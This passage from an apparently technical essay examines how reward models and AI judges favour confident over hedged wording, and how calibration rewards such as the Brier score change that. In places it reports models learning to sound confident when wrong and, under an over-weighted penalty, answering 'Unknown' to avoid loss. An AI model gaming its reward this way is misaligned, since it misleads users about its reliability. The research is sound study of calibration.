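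This could happen because of the loss function. Suppose the reward model gives assertive wording a bonus $b$, and the preferred answer scores $d$ higher than the rejected one on everything else. When only the rejected answer is assertive, the gap between their scores is $d - b$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(d-b)$. This loss keeps falling as $b$ falls, even after $b$ becomes negative. The pair therefore trains the model to penalize assertive wording, not just to stop rewarding it.

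Adding the reverse case solves the problem. If the training data also includes a version in which only the preferred answer is assertive, the combined loss is

$$L(b) = -\log \sigma(d-b) - \log \sigma(d+b)$$

Swapping $b$ for $-b$ leaves this unchanged, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so its lowest point is at $b = 0$. With $d$ set to 1, the losses are:

| Bonus for assertive wording | Only the rejected answer assertive | Both versions included |
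|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| −3 | 0.02 | 2.15 |

In practice, ordinary pairs in the training data limit the over-correction, because some of their preferred answers are assertive too. PPO-M, the method that Leng and colleagues used for numerical confidence, includes both versions of both answers, but it is designed to make the reward model favour high confidence in preferred answers, not to reduce the bonus to zero.

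Zhou and colleagues added assertiveness only to rejected answers and left the preferred ones unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches a model to reject confident mistakes. To directly teach it to accept hedged correct answers, the data would also need pairs in which a correct answer that includes "I'm not sure" is preferred to a plain wrong one. The judges in EMBER mostly erred by rejecting correct answers that were hedged.

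### Separating tone from quality

Another approach is to let the reward model detect a feature but keep it out of the score. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for length. JudgeBiasBench describes ODIN's method as separating length from quality in the reward head, the part of the model that produces the score. A version for tone could have one output for assertiveness and another for everything else, and use only the second to train the policy.

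Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a related system, which shows how such a separation can work. Their reward model converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that. Their data came from raters who were judging either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the two groups mostly saw different types of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wanted the scores not to depend on the type of prompt, so they added an adversary, a second network that tries to guess from the representation what the rater was judging. They trained the two networks against each other:

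$$\min_{\text{reward model}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; L_R - \lambda L_{adv}$$

$L_R$ is the reward model's loss on the preference labels, $L_{adv}$ is the adversary's error, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the adversary gets. The adversary is trained to reduce its error, while the reward model is trained to fit the labels and increase the adversary's error. This training made the reward model more accurate when raters judged types of prompt that their group had rarely seen.

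For tone, the adversary could be trained to predict how assertive an answer is. But tone and correctness are related. If confident answers are usually right, removing information about tone from the representation may also remove some of the evidence that an answer is correct.

*RRM* (2025), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, changes the training data instead of the reward model. It adds training pairs, chosen with the help of a causal model, to remove what *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* calls "context-free artifacts", features that raise a score whatever the prompt. Confident phrasing could be one of these. A developer could counter it by adding pairs in which a hedged answer to the prompt is labeled as better than a confident answer to a different prompt. A reward model would have to use the prompt to rank such a pair correctly. But these pairs are easy to rank, so they would teach the model little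 about comparing two answers that both address the prompt.

### Subtracting the effect of tone

Researchers can also estimate the effect of tone and subtract it. *Length-controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, adjusts for length in this way when an AI judge compares models. The regression on quality and tone described earlier would allow the same adjustment for assertiveness.

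Suppose a trained policy wins 65% of its comparisons with the starting model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its answers are on average 0.5 points more assertive, and each point of assertiveness adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning. The win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.62, of which tone accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40:

$$\log\frac{0.65}{0.35} - 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.62 - 0.40 = 0.22, \qquad \sigma(0.22) \approx 0.55$$

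At equal assertiveness, the policy would win about 55% of the time. Two-thirds of its advantage in log-odds came from tone.

This corrects an evaluation, but training needs corrected labels. The same subtraction works on a soft label. If the judge assigns a 70% probability that a confident answer is better than a hedged one, and the confident answer is one point more assertive, subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds lowers that probability to 51%.

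A hard label contains no probability to adjust. In that case, the developer can add the effect of tone to the reward model's loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + \beta_t\,(t_c - t_r)\big)$$

Here $t_c$ and $t_r$ are the assertiveness ratings of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\beta_t$ is the effect of one rating point. The last term accounts for tone's effect on the verdict, so the scores have to account only for the rest. Policy training then uses the scores without the tone term. The developer has to fix $\beta_t$ in advance, preferably from a test with counterfactual pairs. If $\beta_t$ were fitted together with the reward model, the data would not determine how much of tone's effect went into the scores and how much into the tone term, because a reward model reads the whole text and can learn to reward tone by itself.

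### When the adjustment removes real quality

The subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of 0.8, which depends on what else the researcher measured. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any property that affects preferences leads to omitted-variable bias, in which the effect of the missing property is attributed to the properties that were measured.

Clarity is a plausible example. Suppose tone has no effect on the judge's choices, but each extra point of clarity adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning. Suppose also that an answer rated one point more assertive is, on average, 0.8 points clearer. A regression that leaves out clarity will then give tone a coefficient of roughly 0.8, although its true effect is zero. Subtracting 0.40 would lower the policy's win rate from 65% to 55% as before, but in this case the 65% was accurate because it reflected clearer answers.

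Mistakes in rating correctness can cause the same problem. If raters miss some errors in hedged answers, the regression will count part of the judge's justified preference for accurate answers as a preference for confidence. If raters miss more errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, the regression can instead underestimate the judge's preference for confidence.

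A counterfactual test is less prone to this problem because it rewrites answers to change their tone while keeping the content the same. But it measures the effect of those particular rewrites, which may differ from the effect of tone in answers that models write without being told what tone to use.

### Adjusting for the setting

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for the setting in which people gave their labels. In one dataset, the setting was whether raters were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. In another, it was which of 18 Reddit communities a post came from. The setting affects both what people ask and which answers they like, so it can create a misleading link between the two.

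The method averages over the possible settings $u$:

$$P\big(A \succ B \mid do(x,A,B)\big) = \sum_u P(A \succ B \mid x,A,B,u)\,P(u)$$

The $do$ notation means the researcher sets the prompt and the answers, so they no longer depend on the setting. In training, Le and colleagues inserted each setting into the prompt in turn, computed the usual DPO loss and averaged the losses. With 18 communities, they sampled four at a time to save computation.

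The resulting policies agreed with held-out human preferences more often than policies trained with ordinary DPO, by 3 to 6 percentage points on the Reddit data and 1 to 3 on the other dataset. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the tests used 256 examples. If so, the smallest gain was two examples, and several of the others could be due to chance.

This method would not remove a judge's bias against hedging. If a judge chooses the hedged answer 40% of the time in every setting, the average over settings is also 40%. The method could help if the judge's bias varied by topic and some topics had more hedged answers than others.

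Tone also does not fit the method's definition of a setting, because it is part of the answers. Le and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything that comes after the prompt and answers are fixed. Their method assumes the researcher has observed every setting that matters.

### Correcting with a small human sample

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do not try to identify individual biases. They combine many AI labels with a small set of human ones and correct for the overall difference. The AI judge also labels the pairs in the human sample, which shows how far its labels change the training loss. In their version of DPO, the corrected loss is

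$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\text{AI}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI}) - \ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

The first sum covers the $N$ pairs with only AI labels, and the second covers the $n$ pairs with both AI and human labels. Each $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair under the label in brackets. The weight $w_i$ gives more influence to human-labelled pairs that resemble those in the larger set, which is needed when different models wrote the answers in the two sets.

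In an invented example, an AI judge chooses the hedged answer in 40% of 10,000 pairs. In a sample of 500 similar pairs that people also label, the judge again chooses the hedged answer 40% of the time, while people choose it 48% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is −8 points, and subtracting it from the original 40% gives a corrected rate of 48%.

The correction depends heavily on the human sample. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of the 500 pairs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.0 points. The human labels alone would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 10,000 AI labels add little precision. They help more when the judge disagrees with people less often.

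Hedges are also rare. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of containing a marker of certainty or doubt, roughly the rate that Kaitlyn Zhou's team found in answers to ordinary prompts. About 49 of 500 random pairs would then contain one, too few to measure an 8-point difference with a standard error below 6 points. A developer who wants to correct for tone should therefore include extra pairs with hedges in the human sample and adjust the weights to account for them.

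Xia and colleagues also propose a version that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, then subtracts the judge's estimated bias. They report that, in experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, policies trained with their methods performed nearly as well as one trained entirely on human labels.

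### Is the human sample unbiased?

Xia and colleagues describe the human labels as limited but accurate. This assumption is doubtful for tone, because human raters in several datasets chose hedged answers less often. The corrected loss would preserve that preference because it treats the human labels as correct.

A small remaining bias can still have a large effect. Suppose that, at equal quality, the AI judge chooses the hedged answer 40% of the time and people choose it 45% of the time. Correcting the AI labels to match people's choices removes half of the bias. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of hedging by (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 0.13. A model that hedged in 5% of its answers would hedge in only 0.7% of them after training. Most of the hedging is still lost, though less than with uncorrected labels, which left hedging in one answer in 1,100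 in the earlier calculation.

If people penalise hedging more than the judge does, the correction makes the labels worse. Movva and colleagues found a 14-point penalty in one dataset, which is larger than the judge's 10-point penalty in the example above. Some of the 14-point penalty was probably a fair response to evasive answers.

Before using the sample, researchers can test whether its human labels depend on tone. One group of raters would label the pairs as written, and another would label the same pairs with the tones of the two answers swapped. If the two groups' verdicts differ more often than verdicts do when unchanged pairs are labeled twice, the human labels depend on tone. Where a question has a known solution, the raters should see it, as they did in EMBER's human comparison.

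For questions without a solution, the developer could average the labels from the two versions, as with an AI judge. Labeling both versions costs more, but the human sample is small.

### When correct answers are never hedged

All the methods that use existing answers also depend on the overlap condition, which requires the data to include every combination of tone and correctness, even confident wrong answers and hedged right ones.

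In practice, trouble starts well before a combination disappears completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following from UltraFeedback. They defined a reward that was one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of answers. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two features had different degrees of correlation:

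| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation between the features in the training data increased from its lowest to its highest level, accuracy hardly changed on new examples like the training data, but it fell by nearly seven points on examples where the usual relationship was reversed. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic. The experiment did not include tone, but tone and correctness are also correlated, and an ordinary test set would be equally poor at revealing the problem.

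Policy training can create the conditions of the last column, by teaching the policy to sound confident when it is wrong.

Changing the reward model's design can help only if the data includes some examples of the combinations that would otherwise be missing. In the experiment with the adversary, when the type of prompt completely determined what raters were judging, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of the two was just below 55%, with or without the adversary. The reward model could not learn which feature mattered because the training data had no examples of those combinations.

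Collecting more ordinary data fills the gap slowly. If 2% of a model's answers are hedged and a third of those are correct, 10,000 answers contain only about 67 that are both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling the features of answers when collecting preferences. For tone, this would mean writing hedged versions of correct answers and confident versions of wrong ones, then labeling them by correctness. Such pairs are easiest to make for questions with known solutions. For advice and essays, somebody first has to decide which answer is better without being influenced by how sure each one sounds.

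## Should confident wording be ignored, or rewarded when it is right?

Preference labels can treat tone fairly either by not depending on how sure an answer sounds, or by favouring answers that sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Most of the controls described so far aim for labels that don't depend on tone. Such labels can stop training from making a policy more assertive, but they don't reward it for expressing doubt when doubt is warranted.

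The table shows scores for four answers under each aim. The right-hand column uses a rule explained below, with an unhedged answer counted as 100% confident and a hedged one as 50% confident.

| Answer | Score that ignores tone | Score that matches tone to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated flatly | 1 | 1 |
| Right, hedged | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, stated flatly | 0 | −1 |

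If the score ignores tone, hedging a guess earns a policy no extra reward. In the exact solution for the best policy, the odds of hedging among answers of equal quality are the same as in the starting model. A model that rarely hedged its mistakes before training will therefore rarely hedge them afterward.

The judges in EMBER met neither standard, because they rated a wrong answer lower when it was hedged than when it was stated plainly. Judges that ignored tone would have rated both versions the same, and judges that rewarded tone for matching accuracy would have rated the hedged version higher.

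The two aims also call for different controls. Rewriting answers in neutral wording, for example, removes expressions of doubt that a developer may want to reward. Rewarding honest doubt requires a way to check which answers are right.

### Why ordinary grading encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests encourage confident mistakes even when the grader has no preference for a confident tone. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. The researchers prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards often uses the same scoring, so it can create the same incentive during training.

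Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

The announcement of the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

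| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose larger deductions, stated in the question itself. The instructions set a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points. (The preprint says 2, apparently by mistake.)

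*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tested a simple way of reducing errors on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who compares models by accuracy would have a reason to reject the method. The paper reports that stating in the question how answers are scored gives developers a reason to adopt it. The paper's argument shows that there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of models' overconfidence comes from it.

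### A reward for honest confidence

A model can convey more by stating how confident it is than by choosing between answering and abstaining. Under a proper scoring rule, if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the model gets its best average score by stating $p$. One such rule is the Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

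Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Averaged over right and wrong answers, this comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time. An answer given with 100% confidence scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. An answer given with 60% confidence scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. Understating confidence also lowers the average, to 0.27 at 30% confidence.

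The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the claim is honest. The reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be right, so the model also gains by giving its best answer.

Without the reward for correctness, the Brier score can favor deliberately wrong answers. An honest claim of 60% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives no penalty.

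The reward is closely related to the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging the threshold scores over many values of $t$ produces a reward for honest confidence. For example, an examiner could draw $t$ at random and count an answer only if the model's stated confidence is above $t$. If the draw has probability density $2(1-t)$, which favors low thresholds, the average score is exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues.

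### Experiments with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. One version received the ordinary reward for correctness and the other the calibration reward. The researchers then tested both on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions:

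| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar questions, accuracy | Unfamiliar questions, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence seems to have been almost 100% every time, since its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1. That confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

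The calibration reward also came with a prompt to analyse uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the prompt accounts for little of the improvement. Adding the prompt to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the calibration reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration reward lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost no change in accuracy. The error is still high on unfamiliar questions, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

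Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained only the confidence score. Llama 3 8B first answered a trivia question, then learned to rate its confidence in that fixed answer from 0 to 10. The rating was rescaled to a probability $q$, and the reward was $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, which is another proper scoring rule. The model could not gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because training did not reward its choice of answer.

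Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. (PPO-M and PPO-C, which rely on a reward model instead of checked answers, had errors of 0.326 and 0.361 in the same comparison.) The improvement carried over to medical questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to common-sense questions, where it was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after.

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of a reward that ignores confidence. They asked small models for a confidence score throughout training but, in one condition, rewarded only correctness. On mathematics problems, a model trained this way remained overconfident, while the same model was well calibrated when trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The other models and datasets showed a similar trend, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

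These experiments score the confidence attached to a final answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

### When nobody can check the answer

All of these rewards require a way to check answers, but developers use AI feedback mostly for tasks where a program cannot check them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a judge model could decide which answers are correct. The policy would then learn to predict the judge's verdict, which may depend on tone.

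In EMBER, Llama-3-8B accepted far fewer answers, right or wrong, when they were hedged. At those acceptance rates, a policy that is right 60% of the time would have 78% of its plain answers accepted, but only 34% of its hedged ones. If a plain answer counts as claiming 100% confidence and a hedged one as claiming 60%, the average reward would be 0.57 for plain answers and 0.05 for hedged ones. The policy would learn to stop hedging, even though the scoring rule is proper.

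A developer could avoid this by giving the judge only a plain version of each answer and scoring the stated confidence separately. This would combine the two aims, because tone would not affect the verdict on content, and the reward for confidence would depend on accuracy. But the judge's other mistakes would still distort the result. Llama-3-8B would accept 78% of the plain answers, so the policy would get the highest reward by stating 78% confidence, although only 60% of its answers are right. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors in checking answers can affect the confidence a model learns.

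Long answers contain many claims, some of which may be checkable. Tan and colleagues describe a method that adds a confidence score to every sentence and bases the reward on whether the sentence is judged factually correct. An earlier study, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), instead trained a model to write long answers that would help readers make calibrated forecasts. Training used cheap substitutes for human readers, but the forecasts of actual readers also became better calibrated. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of models trained for factuality alone.

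Neither method helps with a judgement of taste, such as which of two poems is more moving. If no fact could show that an answer is right or wrong, its tone can't be compared with its accuracy, so the developer can only try to keep tone from affecting the label.

### Could a model hedge everything?

Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, doubting every answer would be a poor strategy. A model that is right 90% of the time receives an average reward of 0.81 if it states 90% confidence, but only 0.65 if it states 50%.

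A model could also give every answer the same middling confidence. Suppose it is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. If it always claims 60%, its calibration error is zero, but users cannot tell which answers need checking. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that calibration error alone can miss this problem. The reward does reflect the difference, averaging 0.36 for the constant claim and 0.45 for claiming 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones.

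But a reward with too much weight on calibration can teach a model to give up. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
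| Brier score alone, as a penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a double penalty, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model can then do better by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, for a reward of zero. Tan and colleagues observed such responses at the end of training. With the double penalty, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another.

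The single penalty avoids this problem, but it never makes abstaining the best choice. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores slightly above zero on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" instead of making such guesses would need a threshold like the one Kalai and colleagues propose.

### What does "probably" mean to a reader?

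The experiments with calibration rewards scored numerical confidence, but the wording of an answer can still mislead. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper, describes a model that reports 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X". A reader who sees only those words has no warning that 15 of the answers are wrong.

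Turning the numbers into words is also difficult because people interpret hedges differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests representing each hedge as a distribution of confidence levels instead of a single number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applies this idea by matching an answer's confidence to a list of hedges, then using a language model to rewrite the answer to fit. However, the distributions come from a group of language models, so they may not reflect how people interpret hedges.

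Even an ambiguous hedge can be more informative than a flat statement. Suppose an answer has a 65% chance of being right, and half of its readers take "probably" to mean 50% while the other half take it to mean 80%. The average squared gap between their confidence and the true chance is 0.0225. If they all take a flat statement to mean 100%, the gap is 0.1225, more than five times as large. Stating the probability would remove the ambiguity, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".
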